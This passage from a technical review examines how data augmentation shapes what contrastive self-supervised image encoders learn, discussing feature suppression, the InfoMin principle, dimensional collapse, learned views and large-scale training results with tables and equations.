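Neither changing the batch size nor using momentum contrast protected the encoder from random bits. Momentum contrast stores embeddings from earlier batches and reuses them as negatives, so the number of negatives no longer depends on the batch size. Its failure also follows from the saturation argument, because even a store of 65,536 embeddings would raise the number of bits required to only 16.

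Chen, Luo and Li also replaced the loss. They kept an alignment term but spread the embeddings out by matching their distribution to a chosen one, such as a normal distribution or a uniform one over a cube. With long enough training, these losses gave nearly the same results as InfoNCE on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, after 800 epochs with a batch size of 128, accuracy ranged from 93.4% to 94.0% across five losses. The new losses did not prevent suppression on RandBit either, so the problem is not specific to InfoNCE.

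Lowering the temperature or putting more weight on spreading the embeddings out helped slightly on CIFAR-10, but both changes gave worse results when there were no random bits.

In preliminary experiments on RandBit, Chen, Luo and Li found that BYOL, whose loss uses no negatives, also suffered from suppression. BYOL depended less than SimCLR on colour distortion, but this advantage may not extend to other easy cues. Chen, Luo and Li expected SwAV, which groups images into clusters, to fail in a similar way because random bits can define perfect clusters, but they left methods of this kind for future work.

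Only the variational autoencoder was largely unaffected by the shortcut. This model compresses an image into a short vector and then tries to reconstruct the image from it. When Chen, Luo and Li trained one on MNIST with random bits added, keeping the model size and other settings the same, the bits had little effect on linear evaluation.

The difference between the losses probably explains this. A vector that records only the random number doesn't help a decoder draw the handwritten digit, so the reconstruction error remains large until the vector also describes the digit. *DualContrast* (2024), a method for separating an object's identity from changes such as rotation, gives some independent support, because it also needed a reconstruction loss to prevent feature suppression. But the RandBit comparison covers only MNIST, whose images are small and simple, so it doesn't show that reconstruction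 would give equally good representations of photographs.

### How augmentation chooses among features

If the loss can reward only about ten bits in a batch of 1,024, the representation's content depends heavily on which shared features are easiest to learn. Augmentation changes which features these are. With colour distortion, for example, more of the ten bits have to come from shapes and textures. Chen, Luo and Li conclude that existing contrastive methods "critically rely on" hand-designed augmentation to favour some features over others. They regard the saturation of the loss as one of the main reasons augmentation matters so much.

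Stronger augmentation therefore helps only if it disrupts the shortcut. In RandBit, heavier cropping and colour distortion would make the picture a less dependable cue and leave the random bits untouched, which could push the encoder further towards the bits. Another theorem by Xue and colleagues covers a similar case, in which augmentation disturbs the class feature but preserves unrelated features, and almost every image has an unrelated feature of its own. In their linear model, the encoder with the smallest weights then ignores the class however large its embedding is. They suggest that this is why larger embeddings did not solve the problem with 15 random bits.

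Anyone who knew about the random bits could remove the shortcut by drawing new bits for each view. The digits in DigitOnImageNet would be harder to remove because they share pixels with the photograph. However, later work, including *Feature Dropout* (2022), has studied learned augmentations that can hide planted digits.

In MultiDigits, it isn't clear that augmentation should hide anything, because Chen, Luo and Li wanted an encoder that represents digits of every size. Erasing the large digit would let the encoder learn the small one, but training would no longer reward it for learning large digits. Augmentation of this kind can change which feature the encoder learns, but it can't make the encoder learn both.

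### Planted features and real ones

Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their images are not fully realistic, and say that competing features are very hard to control in large collections of real photographs. RandBit in particular is close to a worst case, because the planted feature is identical in both views, easy to read and unrelated to the picture's content. Natural cues are usually less clear-cut. Two crops of a beach have similar but not identical colours, and colour also gives some information about the objects in a photograph, since polar bears tend to appear against white.

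Results on real photographs suggest that natural shortcuts do less damage than planted ones. SimCLR lost about a third of its ImageNet accuracy when Grill and colleagues removed colour distortion, but its representation was still far better than one containing no information about the image. The experiments with planted features show that a shortcut can suppress other features almost completely, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary data.

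*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio embeddings, mentions this gap, observing that Chen, Luo and Li, like Robinson and colleagues, demonstrated suppression by manipulating the inputs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also use artificial data for their clearest example in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*. They generated points with 18 coordinates, of which two determined the class and 16 were random noise. The augmentation added too little noise to each coordinate to hide its original value, so the 16 random coordinates still helped to match views. In the single run they report, a classifier using SimCLR's representation reached 58.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

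Wu and colleagues also tested their training method on microscope images of blood cells, to distinguish one form of leukaemia from others. The method classified 18 of 24 patients correctly, compared with 16 for SimCLR. A difference of two patients is too small to establish an improvement. Even a larger difference would not show that suppression caused it, because nobody had measured which cell features SimCLR had failed to learn.

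## How strong should augmentation be, and when does it do harm?

In the SimCLR paper's strength experiment, accuracy was still rising slightly at the full colour setting, so it was unclear how much stronger the distortion could usefully be. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, tested settings up to two and a half times as strong and found that accuracy eventually falls. Their explanation is that, beyond some strength, an augmentation removes information the later task needs as well as the shortcuts.

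### The InfoMin principle

Tian and colleagues propose that two views should share the information needed for the later task and as little else as possible. They call this the InfoMin principle and measure the shared information using mutual information, the number of bits one view provides about the other.

Suppose a collection of photographs has eight equally common colour mixes and four equally common kinds of animal, and colour and animal are unrelated. Two views that show the same colours and the same animal share 3 + 2 = 5 bits, but recognising the animal takes only 2 of them. Randomising the colours of each view removes the other 3, which is ideal for this task. If the crops then become so small that many of them miss the animal, the views share less than 2 bits and the encoder can't learn everything it needs to recognise the animals.

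In symbols, let x be the photograph, y the label that the later task asks for, and v₁ and v₂ the two views. The best views solve

$$\min_{v_1, v_2} I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

The condition means that each view alone contains as much information about the label as the whole photograph does, an amount written I(x; y). Two views that meet it must share at least I(x; y), because both contain all of the photograph's information about the label. The best views share exactly that much. If they share less, the representation lacks information needed for the task, and if they share more, it also holds irrelevant detail, which can make a later classifier generalise worse.

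The InfoMin proof assumes that the encoder keeps everything the two views share and nothing else. If so, an encoder given two views with the same colour mix would record both the colours and the animal, and the colours would only be unnecessary extra information. Real encoders often violate this assumption. In experiments by Chen, Luo and Li, an easy cue made the encoder drop other information that both views shared. A shortcut can therefore do more damage than the InfoMin argument implies, and views that are optimal in theory don't guarantee a good representation.

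### Accuracy at different strengths

Tian and colleagues measured the effect of augmentation strength using momentum contrast (MoCo). At each setting, they trained an encoder on ImageNet for 100 epochs with 65,536 stored negatives, then tested it with linear evaluation. For colour, they varied the strength from 0.125 to 2.5, where 1.0 is SimCLR's standard setting. Accuracy rose until about 1.0 and then declined.

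The cropping experiments varied the smallest share of the image's area that a crop may cover, so a lower bound means stronger augmentation. The best bound was 0.2. With a nonlinear projection head, the bound of 0.08 commonly used in supervised training lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point compared with 0.2. With this head, accuracy also changed more steeply around the best settings for both augmentations, so tuning matters more.

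Each of these curves varies one augmentation, but accuracy kept improving as Tian and colleagues combined colour jitter with blur and RandAugment (a set of standard image changes applied at random). They concluded that even this combination had not reached its best point. The combination gave 63.6% accuracy after 100 epochs. Adding views made of shuffled tiles raised this to 65.9%, and a nonlinear projection head raised it to 67.3%.

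After 800 epochs, the full recipe reached 73.0%, about 2 points higher than an improved version of MoCo trained for the same number of epochs (71.1%). The tiles and RandAugment probably account for most of that gain. MoCo is a fairer comparison than SimCLR, which reached 69.3% after 1,000 epochs.

The single-peaked curve also appears when the views differ in other ways. In one experiment, the two views were 64-pixel patches from the same large photograph. As the patches moved further apart, they shared less information, and accuracy rose until the offset reached 128 pixels, then fell.

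However, accuracy depends on what information the views share as well as how much. Tian and colleagues also split each image into two views, a blurred copy and the fine detail that the blur had removed. The estimated shared information was highest at a blur width of 0.7. Widening the blur from there reduced the shared information, and accuracy rose up to a width of 1.0 and then fell. Narrowing the blur also reduced the shared information, but accuracy fell from the start.

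The mutual information estimates are rough because they come from the InfoNCE loss, through the bound log K − ℓ, and so depend on how well a particular network matches the views. Tian and colleagues therefore kept the network fixed within each plot. The curves are good evidence that too much augmentation lowers accuracy, but they can't be used to predict the best setting for a new dataset.

### The best views depend on the task

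In the example with animals and colour mixes, randomising the colours is ideal for recognising animals but useless for sorting photographs by colour. Tian and colleagues showed the same conflict using artificial videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph. The first view was the opening ten frames. The second was a single image that shared chosen features with a later frame, such as the digit or the background, and had its other features set at random.

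They then froze the encoder and trained a linear readout for each of three tasks. Lower numbers are better in all three columns, and guessing among the ten digits or ten kinds of background gives an error of about 90%.

| What the views shared | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
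| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |
| Supervised training | 3.4 | 45.3 | 0.93 |

The choice of augmentation determines which tasks this encoder will serve. An augmentation that replaced the background would make the encoder useful for reading digits but almost unable to recognise backgrounds. When the views shared all three features, the encoder learned the background and almost nothing about the digit, so keeping every feature doesn't produce an encoder for all three tasks. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background carries the most information and serves as a shortcut.

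If some labels are available, they can guide the choice of augmentation. Tian and colleagues trained a second network to recolour images so that the views shared as little information as possible. Without labels, this network often removed too much, and its results varied between runs. They then added a requirement that each view support classification, using 5,000 labelled images. This raised accuracy on STL-10, a ten-class set of photographs, to 86.0%, compared with 81.5% for ordinary red, green and blue channels. With a colour format that already separates brightness from colour, the gain was only 0.4 points.

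### Tasks that need colour

Colour distortion is the standard remedy for colour matching, but different kinds of flowers, birds and food often differ in colour. *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa et al., 2022) tries a milder distortion that imitates changes in lighting. It tints the whole image with the colour of light that an ideal glowing body gives off at a chosen temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, ranging from orange at low temperatures to bluish at high ones. It also changes brightness and contrast. A red flower may look more orange or purple, but it won't turn green, as it can with SimCLR's distortion.

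Most of these experiments used SimSiam, which resembles BYOL and has no negatives, but Zini and colleagues repeated the main comparison with SimCLR. They trained encoders on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and ran linear evaluation on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Colour changes | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
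| SimSiam | None | 41.9 | 36.5 |
| SimSiam | Standard | 59.9 | 30.0 |
| SimSiam | Lighting only | 47.3 | 42.8 |
| SimCLR | Standard | 57.0 | 35.3 |
| SimCLR | Lighting only | 47.8 | 45.0 |

Standard colour distortion raised SimSiam's score by 18 points on CIFAR-100 but lowered it by more than 6 on flowers. Replacing that distortion with the lighting changes lowered SimCLR's score by 9 points on CIFAR-100 and raised it by nearly 10 on flowers.

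Most of the effect of the standard distortion came from random conversion to grey. SimSiam with colour jitter but no grey images scored 42.0% and 37.0%, nearly the same as with no colour changes at all. Grill and colleagues, however, had found that jitter alone recovered most of the benefit on ImageNet. The two experiments differ in training method, network and image size, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

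The flower result also reversed with larger images. Zini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels instead of 32 by 32. Standard colour distortion now did better than the lighting changes on flowers (93.2% to 90.3%) and on vegetables and fruit (67.6% to 65.8%). The lighting changes still did better on birds (56.3% to 54.5%) and especially on textures (77.4% to 71.4%). They suspect that large images show enough shape and texture to identify a flower, so colour adds little. If so, knowing that a task involves colourful objects isn't enough to predict whether colour distortion will harm it.

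The two kinds of encoder learned different things. Concatenating their representations gave 74.7% on vegetables and fruit. Concatenating the representations of two encoders that both used the standard distortion gave 70.6%, so the larger representation doesn't explain the whole gain. The drawback is having to train and run two encoders.

Zini and colleagues also tested colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's colour under different lights. They trained linear classifiers on images of birds and of vegetables and fruit, assuming ordinary daylight, and then tinted the test images. Accuracy stayed almost steady between 4,000 and 14,000 kelvin for the encoder trained with lighting changes. For the encoder trained with standard distortion, accuracy fell as the light moved away from white, even though this encoder had seen far more extreme colours in training. The comparison somewhat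 favours the first encoder, because its training tinted images in the same way as the test.

### Polyp segmentation

In medical images, colour distortion and blur could remove faint details that matter for diagnosis. Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo (2025), in *Stronger is not better*, tested augmentations for polyp segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to a polyp. They pretrained with SimCLR, using either its usual augmentations (crops, colour distortion and blur) or a basic set (resizing, rotation and horizontal flips), and then trained a U-Net segmentation network on the labels.

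The table gives the overlap between the predicted and true polyp areas, as a fraction of the area that either covers.

| Batch size | Starting weights | SimCLR's augmentations | Basic augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Random | 0.693 | 0.726 |
| 16 | Random | 0.731 | 0.757 |
| 32 | Random | 0.756 | 0.776 |
| 64 | From ImageNet | 0.819 | 0.820 |

The basic set did better each time, but the study used only one dataset of 1,000 images, with 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing, and it reports no repeated runs. The difference shrank from 0.033 in the first row of the table to 0.001 in the last. The last row changes both the batch size and the starting weights, so the table doesn't show which change removed the difference.

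The batches were also tiny for contrastive learning, at eight images against 4,096 in SimCLR's default. Telling eight images apart takes 3 bits rather than 12, so an encoder could probably do it with very simple cues under either set of augmentations. The basic set hardly changes an image's colours, so by the colour-histogram argument it should have produced a worse encoder. Either matching by colour did little harm here or the later training with labels repaired the damage.

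Idris and colleagues conclude that augmentations should suit the dataset and need not be strong. This advice is reasonable, but their experiment can't show that SimCLR's augmentations destroyed medical detail. They replaced the crops, the colour distortion and the blur at once, and any of these changes might have caused the difference.

### Dimensional collapse

Strong augmentation can also cause dimensional collapse, in which embeddings vary along fewer independent directions than they have dimensions. For example, embeddings of 128 numbers may vary along far fewer than 128 directions. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*.

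Their argument uses the simplest possible encoder, a single matrix W that turns an input x into an embedding z = Wx. Augmentation adds random noise to x. The InfoNCE loss then has two opposing effects on W. Pushing negatives apart stretches the directions in which different inputs differ, and pulling positive pairs together shrinks the directions in which two views of the same input differ. Jing and colleagues show that, under gradient descent with very small steps, W changes at the rate

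$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W(\Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1)$$

Here Σ₀ is a weighted covariance matrix for the differences between inputs, and Σ₁ is one for the differences between views of the same input. If both matrices stayed fixed, the solution would be

$$W(t) = W(0)\,e^{(\Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1)t}$$

W shrinks towards zero in any direction where augmentation causes more variation than the data do, because the exponent there is negative. Suppose the data have variance 1 in each of two directions, and augmentation adds variance 0 in the first and 2 in the second. The net growth rates are then +1 and −1. After five units of time, W has grown by a factor of about 148 in the first direction and shrunk to less than 1% of its original size in the second.

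Jing and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with 16 input directions, adding noise to eight of them. Strong noise made part of W vanish. Treating the matrices as fixed is only an approximation, because their weights depend on the embeddings and change during training, but the basic competition between stretching and shrinking doesn't depend on that assumption.

The same process explains how augmentation is supposed to work. If one of the directions is overall colour, strong colour distortion removes colour from the embedding, whether colour is a shortcut or something the later task needs. In the linear case, the encoder discards a feature only if augmentation varies it more than the data do. Jing and colleagues say the corresponding condition for nonlinear networks would be more complicated and would depend on the network's capacity.

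Real contrastive encoders partly collapse. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs and found that its 128-dimensional embeddings had almost no variation in several directions. Strong augmentation may not have been responsible, because they also describe a second mechanism that causes collapse under weak augmentation in networks with more than one layer. The layers' strongest directions line up and grow quickly together, while the weakest grow so slowly that they contribute almost nothing.

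The collapse may also do less damage than it appears to, because users discard the projection head. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) notes that representations collapse after the head, to a degree that depends on the method, but do not collapse before it. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a head, the representation itself collapsed, and linear evaluation accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 66.5% with the usual nonlinear head. The head seems to prevent much of the damage, but not all of it. When Zini and colleagues tested the encoder alone, standard colour distortion still lowered accuracy on small flower images.

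### Separate embedding spaces

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, try to get the benefit of an augmentation without discarding the information it changes. Their method, Leave-one-out Contrastive Learning (LooC), builds on MoCo and uses one encoder with several projection heads, each with its own embedding space and loss.

When rotation is the only augmentation treated separately, training uses three views of each photograph. The first and third share the same random rotation, and the second has a new one. In the general space, the encoder has to match the first view to the second, so that space can ignore rotation. In the rotation space, it has to match the first view to the third, with the second view and the other photographs as negatives. To do this, the encoder has to keep information about how the photograph is turned.

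Xiao and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes and used linear evaluation for two tasks, recognising the objects and detecting which of four rotations an image had undergone. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Rotation | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo with rotation | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| MoCo, both views rotated equally | 45.5 | 78.1 |
| LooC with rotation | 65.2 | 80.2 |

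Adding rotation augmentation to MoCo lowered its accuracy by nearly 18 points on the rotation task and by 1.6 points on object recognition. LooC reduced the drop in object recognition to 0.8 points and detected rotation better than the original MoCo.

With colour and rotation both treated separately, accuracy on about 1,000 species of plants and animals was 44.0%, up from 36.2% for MoCo, but accuracy on ImageNet objects fell from 81.0% to 79.2%. Joining the features from all the heads gave 46.1% on species and 81.2% on objects, but made the representation larger. This MoCo baseline did not use rotation, so the extra augmentation may account for part of the improvement on species.

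Separate spaces don't remove every conflict. LooC with rotation was better than MoCo at recognising objects from unusual viewpoints (34.2% versus 29.2%), but worse on images with noise, blur and similar damage (42.7% versus 48.2%). Someone also has to choose beforehand which augmentations get their own space, and each one needs an extra view and head.

### Training on more images

The ImageNet experiments above used at most about 1.3 million photographs. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) trained on up to 142 million. They used DINOv2, a self-distillation method without negatives. As in BYOL, a student network learns to match a slowly changing teacher network that receives another view of the image. For a second loss, patches of the image are hidden from the student, which learns to predict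 the teacher's features for them.

Moutakanni and colleagues compared four settings. The first used the usual crops, colour changes, blur and flips, chosen separately for each view. The second applied the same colour changes and other non-cropping augmentations to every view of an image. The third used only crops of varying scale, and the fourth only crops of a fixed scale. All four kept the hidden patches. The table gives linear evaluation results for a large network trained on the 142 million images, with per cent accuracy on ImageNet and species classification, and a segmentation score.

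| Augmentation | ImageNet | Species | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each view | 84.4 | 73.6 | 45.6 |
| Same for every view | 84.0 | 73.6 | 44.8 |
| Crops of varying scale | 83.5 | 71.1 | 44.4 |
| Crops at a fixed scale | 83.4 | 71.4 | 43.5 |

Removing everything except the fixed-scale crops lowered the score by 1 point on ImageNet and by about 2 on each of the other tests. When the patch-prediction loss and the hidden patches were also removed, the drop on ImageNet was 1.9 points. These drops are small compared with the 27.6 points that SimCLR lost and the 13.1 that BYOL lost with cropping alone.

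The amount of data mattered. When Moutakanni and colleagues trained on ImageNet's standard training set, the encoders trained without colour changes fell much further behind, and longer training made them worse, probably because they overfitted. Augmentation also helped larger networks more. The gap between the usual augmentations and the better crop-only setting grew from 0.6 points for the two smallest networks to 1.5 for the largest.

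Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by making the training images more varied, and that making the encoder ignore colour matters less. Their best evidence comes from the second setting, which adds this variety without requiring the encoder to match differently coloured views. It scored 1.3 points below the usual setting with ImageNet's standard training set, and 0.4 points below with 142 million images.

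That evidence may not carry over to contrastive learning. If both views of a photograph receive the same random tint, the tint helps distinguish them from the negatives, much as the random bits did in Chen, Luo and Li's experiments. Xiao and colleagues' rotation experiment is a small contrastive test of a similar idea. Rotating both views equally gave lower object accuracy than rotating them separately or not rotating them at all.

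Training settings also affect how much augmentation seems to matter. When crops of varying scale were the only augmentation, DINOv2 trained on ImageNet's standard training set reached 49.6% accuracy with settings tuned for long training on large datasets, and 78.7% with settings tuned for short training on ImageNet. Changing only the learning rate raised the 49.6% to 74.2%. Some of SimCLR's large drop in accuracy without colour distortion could have a similar cause, if its settings suited only strong augmentation.

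Even the simplest setting in these experiments kept one strong augmentation, cropping. Its smaller crops were 98 pixels wide, from 256 by 256 pixel images, so each covered about 15% of the picture. The results therefore show that DINOv2 can do without colour distortion, blur and changes of scale, but not that it can learn from nearly identical views.

The simplest setting was often slightly better than the usual one on images unlike those used in training. It scored 0.2 to 2.5 points higher on three of four chest X-ray datasets and 0.3 lower on the fourth. It scored 4.8 points higher on traffic signs and 3.2 lower on logos. Colour invariance made no difference on the species test in the table, where separate and shared colour changes both gave 73.6%.

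Moutakanni and colleagues acknowledge that other training methods might behave differently, and they didn't train a contrastive encoder at this scale. One reason to expect a difference is that the batch size in SimCLR determines how many photographs the encoder has to tell apart at once. Adding millions of photographs to the dataset doesn't change that number, so colour could remain just as useful for matching the views.

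## By what mechanism does stronger augmentation change what is learned?

Without colour distortion, SimCLR loses about 22 points of accuracy on ImageNet, and researchers have explained this in three ways. The distortion may make the encoder invariant to colour. It may instead leave colour in the representation but make colour too unreliable for matching views, so the encoder also has to learn shapes. Or it may make views of different dogs look more alike, pulling their embeddings together, which would improve accuracy even if colour had never been a shortcut.

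The right choice of augmentations depends on which explanation is correct. If stronger augmentation works by making the representation invariant to the features it alters, it should alter only features that no later task needs. If it works by making those features unreliable for matching views, it can alter useful features too, provided that some views still show them. If it works by making views of different images overlap, it should alter whatever makes two members of the same class look different.

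### Separating features from noise

Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved a version of the first explanation for a network with one hidden layer. In their model, every input is a sum

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The vector z lists d hidden features, almost all of which are zero in any one input. The matrix M spreads each feature thinly over many coordinates of x. The second part, ξ, is random noise that is independent in every coordinate. The noise is much larger in total than the features, and it never repeats, whereas each feature appears in many inputs.

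Without augmentation, the two views are the same input, so the noise in that input identifies it perfectly. Wen and Li proved that the network's output then depends almost entirely on the noise. The contrastive loss falls close to zero, but a linear classifier on top of the output fails no matter how many labeled examples it is trained on.

Their augmentation is a simplified form of cropping. It keeps a random half of the coordinates for one view and the other half for its partner:

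$$x^{+} = 2Dx, \qquad x^{++} = 2(I-D)x$$

Here D is a diagonal matrix of random zeros and ones, and the factor 2 compensates for the coordinates set to zero. The noise in one half of the coordinates gives no information about the noise in the other, so noise no longer helps to match the views. A hidden feature covers so many coordinates that it still appears in both halves. Wen and Li proved that the network now learns the hidden features and almost none of the noise, a principle they call feature decoupling.

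The same argument may explain why cropping alone leaves colour matching intact. Splitting an image removes only cues that vary independently from place to place, so it leaves a photograph's overall tint, which is the same in both halves. Wen and Li's experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. With crops alone, the network kept filters that mixed colours, and the classes did not separate well in a plot of the representations. When they added colour distortion, the filters showed clearer edges and shapes.

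Wen and Li also found that a supervised network had more colourful filters than a contrastive one, but they trained the supervised network without colour distortion, which may explain the difference without any effect from the labels. Their evidence from real networks consists mostly of plots and pictures of filters. The proof relies on simple data, and during training Wen and Li set by hand how strongly an input must excite each neuron before the neuron responds. They think that images would need a data model in which features are built from other features, and a deeper network to learn them.

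### The case against pure invariance

In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin and colleagues argue that invariance can't be the only purpose of augmentation. Common augmentations change features that people want to keep, such as the hue of a bird or the brightness that distinguishes day from night. Researchers who wanted an encoder to ignore colour could convert every image to grey, but they usually convert only some training views because colour is useful for many tasks.

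Their third argument is mathematical. Repeated brightness changes can turn any photograph completely black. If an encoder f gave exactly the same output before and after every brightness change, then for any two photographs a and b

$$f(a) = f(\text{black}) = f(b)$$

An encoder that was perfectly invariant to brightness would therefore give every photograph the same output, and be useless.

This rules out exact invariance, but little else. SimCLR changes the brightness of a view once, by a limited amount. An encoder can be nearly unaffected by one such change and still respond to a hundred applied in succession.

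Measurements of rotation suggest that encoders become only partly invariant. Xiao and colleagues' MoCo encoder still predicted rotation better than chance after training with random rotations, and SimCLR's encoder kept much more information about rotation than its projection head did. Invariance therefore seems to describe the head's output well, but it describes the encoder's representation, which is the one people use, less well.

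### Learned views that obscure easy features

Tamkin and colleagues propose that augmentation works as feature dropout: it removes or obscures a feature in some views, so the encoder can't depend on that feature alone. The name refers to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. To test the idea, they used a viewmaker network, which learns to produce augmentations. It receives an image x and some random numbers δ, and outputs a pattern V(x, δ) to add to the image:

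$$\text{view} = x + \epsilon\,\frac{V(x,\delta)}{\lVert V(x,\delta)\rVert_1}$$

Training adjusts the encoder to lower the contrastive loss and the viewmaker to raise it. ε limits the total change the viewmaker can make. For images, ε was 0.05 times the number of pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The viewmaker can spread this change evenly or concentrate it on one part of the image.

Tamkin and colleagues overlaid shapes, digits or letters on CIFAR-10 photographs and trained SimCLR with either its standard augmentations or the learned ones. They then used linear evaluation to test how well each model recognised the photographed object and the overlay. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

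| Overlay | Object, learned views | Object, standard views | Overlay, learned views | Overlay, standard views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 86.2 | – | – |
| Shape | 79.8 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Digit | 69.3 | 58.8 | 94.3 | 86.7 |
| Letter | 71.9 | 74.8 | 96.9 | 94.1 |

When digits were added to the photographs, the learned views did better than the standard ones on both tasks. The standard views did slightly better on plain photographs, so the learned views are not better in general. With letters, the learned views did 2.9 points worse on objects and 2.8 points better on letters. Suppression remained considerable even in the best case, since adding digits lowered object accuracy by about 15 points with the learned views, compared with 27 with the standard ones.

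A similar experiment overlaid spoken digits on recordings of a café, machinery or traffic. With one standard set of augmentations, which alters the pitch and speed of the recording, accuracy at identifying the background was 100% without speech but only 43.3% with it, close to the 33% expected from guessing. With learned views, background accuracy was 97.0% when speech was added. Learned views also gave higher accuracy on digits with background sound (60.8% against 53.6%), though this was well below the 92.4% they reached on speech alone.

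Another standard set of augmentations masks out bands of time and frequency. It scored 47.2% on the background with speech added, but suppression by speech can't explain this failure because it scored only 32.6% on the background alone.

The viewmaker's learned changes often fell on the overlay, adding pixels to the digits and letter-like marks over the letters. To measure the effect, Tamkin and colleagues made 1,200 altered views of one image and tested whether a classifier could still recognise the overlay. They used an encoder trained on standard augmentations, so it had not adapted to the viewmaker's changes. The views fell into two groups, one in which the overlay was recognisable and one in which it was not.

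When they repeated the test with the encoder trained on the learned views, the two groups disappeared and recognition was good throughout. This weakens the claim that the viewmaker destroyed the information. Many of the altered digits were probably still present but harder to read, which may have made them a poor shortcut early in training.

A control experiment supports the explanation more directly. Tamkin and colleagues prevented the viewmaker from changing anything inside the overlaid shape, letter or digit. Object accuracy on the photographs fell from 79.8% to 26.0% with shapes, from 71.9% to 23.2% with letters, and from 69.3% to 50.7% with digits, while the encoder still recognised shapes and digits about 95% of the time. Leaving the overlay intact was therefore very harmful, but the restricted viewmaker could raise the loss only by disturbing the photograph, which may also have made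 the photograph a less reliable cue. The control can't separate the two effects.

### Why noise in one feature can help another

Tamkin and colleagues also proved a theorem about this effect in a linear model. Each input has K separate features, and the encoder has one weight vector θₖ for each. The ideal θₖ points along a direction μₖ. A classifier for feature k is wrong 50% of the time when the angle between θₖ and μₖ is 90 degrees, 25% of the time at 45 degrees, and never at zero. The correlation between the two views in feature k is αₖ, which lies between 0 and 1, and adding noise to the feature lowers it.

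The theorem compares two small gradient steps from the same starting weights, one with extra noise in feature j and one without. With the noise, the expected angle for any other feature k after the step is smaller, so the encoder has learned feature k better. This holds under three conditions, in which C is a fixed constant:

$$|\theta_k^\top \mu_k| \le \frac{1-\alpha_j^2}{C}\lVert\theta_k\rVert, \qquad \lVert\theta_j\rVert^3 \le |\theta_j^\top\mu_j|, \qquad \lVert\theta_k\rVert^2 \le \frac{\alpha_k(1-\alpha_j^2)}{C}$$

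The first condition requires that the encoder has not yet learned feature k well. The second holds if the encoder has already learned something about the noisy feature j and the weights are small. The third also requires small weights, and a penalty on large weights can keep them small.

The gradient for each feature is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the encoder assigns to the correct partner. If an easy feature has brought p to 0.95, this factor is only 0.05, and the encoder learns other features slowly. If stronger augmentation then adds noise to the easy feature and lowers p to 0.60, the factor rises to 0.40, which is eight times as large. This reverses the saturation that Chen, Luo and Li described, because the noise makes the task hard again and learning other features reduces the loss more.

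The theorem does not cover an encoder that has started to learn a second feature alongside a shortcut that both views share perfectly, such as the random bits in RandBit. If both views share feature j perfectly, then αⱼ = 1, and the third condition holds only when θₖ is zero.

In simulations, Tamkin and colleagues trained an encoder on one weak feature, with a correlation of at most 0.5, and 50 dominant features that both views shared perfectly. After 50 training steps, they added noise to all the dominant features and trained for another 100 steps. The encoder learned the weak feature faster than it did without noise, with little harm to the dominant ones. The benefit was smaller when they added noise to fewer features.

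### Limited room in the encoder

The theory of Xue and colleagues suggests another way in which noise could help. It uses a simpler contrastive loss,

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big]$$

where x⁺ is the partner of x and x⁻ is an independent view. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated with average zero, and that one output of a linear encoder records a single feature with squared weight a. If the feature has variance v in each view, of which the two views share s, then this output contributes

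$$-2as + a^2v^2$$

to the loss. The best choice is a = s/v², which makes the contribution −(s/v)². If augmentation leaves every feature unchanged, s equals v and each feature lowers the loss by exactly 1. But a feature with a larger variance needs a smaller weight. An encoder with too few outputs for all the features, and a preference for small weights, will therefore keep the features that vary most. This is the result that Xue and colleagues proved.

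If a colour feature has variance 4 and a class feature has variance 1, an encoder with one output and the smallest possible weights records colour. If augmentation then adds noise of variance 4 to colour, colour's total variance rises to 8, but the views share 4 of it, so recording colour lowers the loss by only 0.25. Recording the class still lowers the loss by 1, so the best encoder records the class instead.

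With two outputs, the best encoder keeps both features and reduces the squared weight on colour from 1/4 to 1/16. The same noise therefore makes the encoder invariant to colour when it has too few outputs for both features, but only less sensitive to colour when it has enough. The invariance and unreliability explanations may therefore partly overlap.

In this loss, noise in colour doesn't make the class feature more valuable. It helps the model learn the class feature only when colour and class compete for limited space in the embedding. With InfoNCE, noise in colour can help even when the embedding is large, because it counteracts saturation.

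The result also depends on which features the augmentation disrupts. Xue and colleagues give the example of digits on colourful backgrounds. Without colour distortion, the background colours are unchanged in both views and can suppress learning of the digits. A larger embedding did not solve this in earlier experiments. Xue and colleagues conclude that augmentation should disrupt the irrelevant features that best distinguish one image from another.

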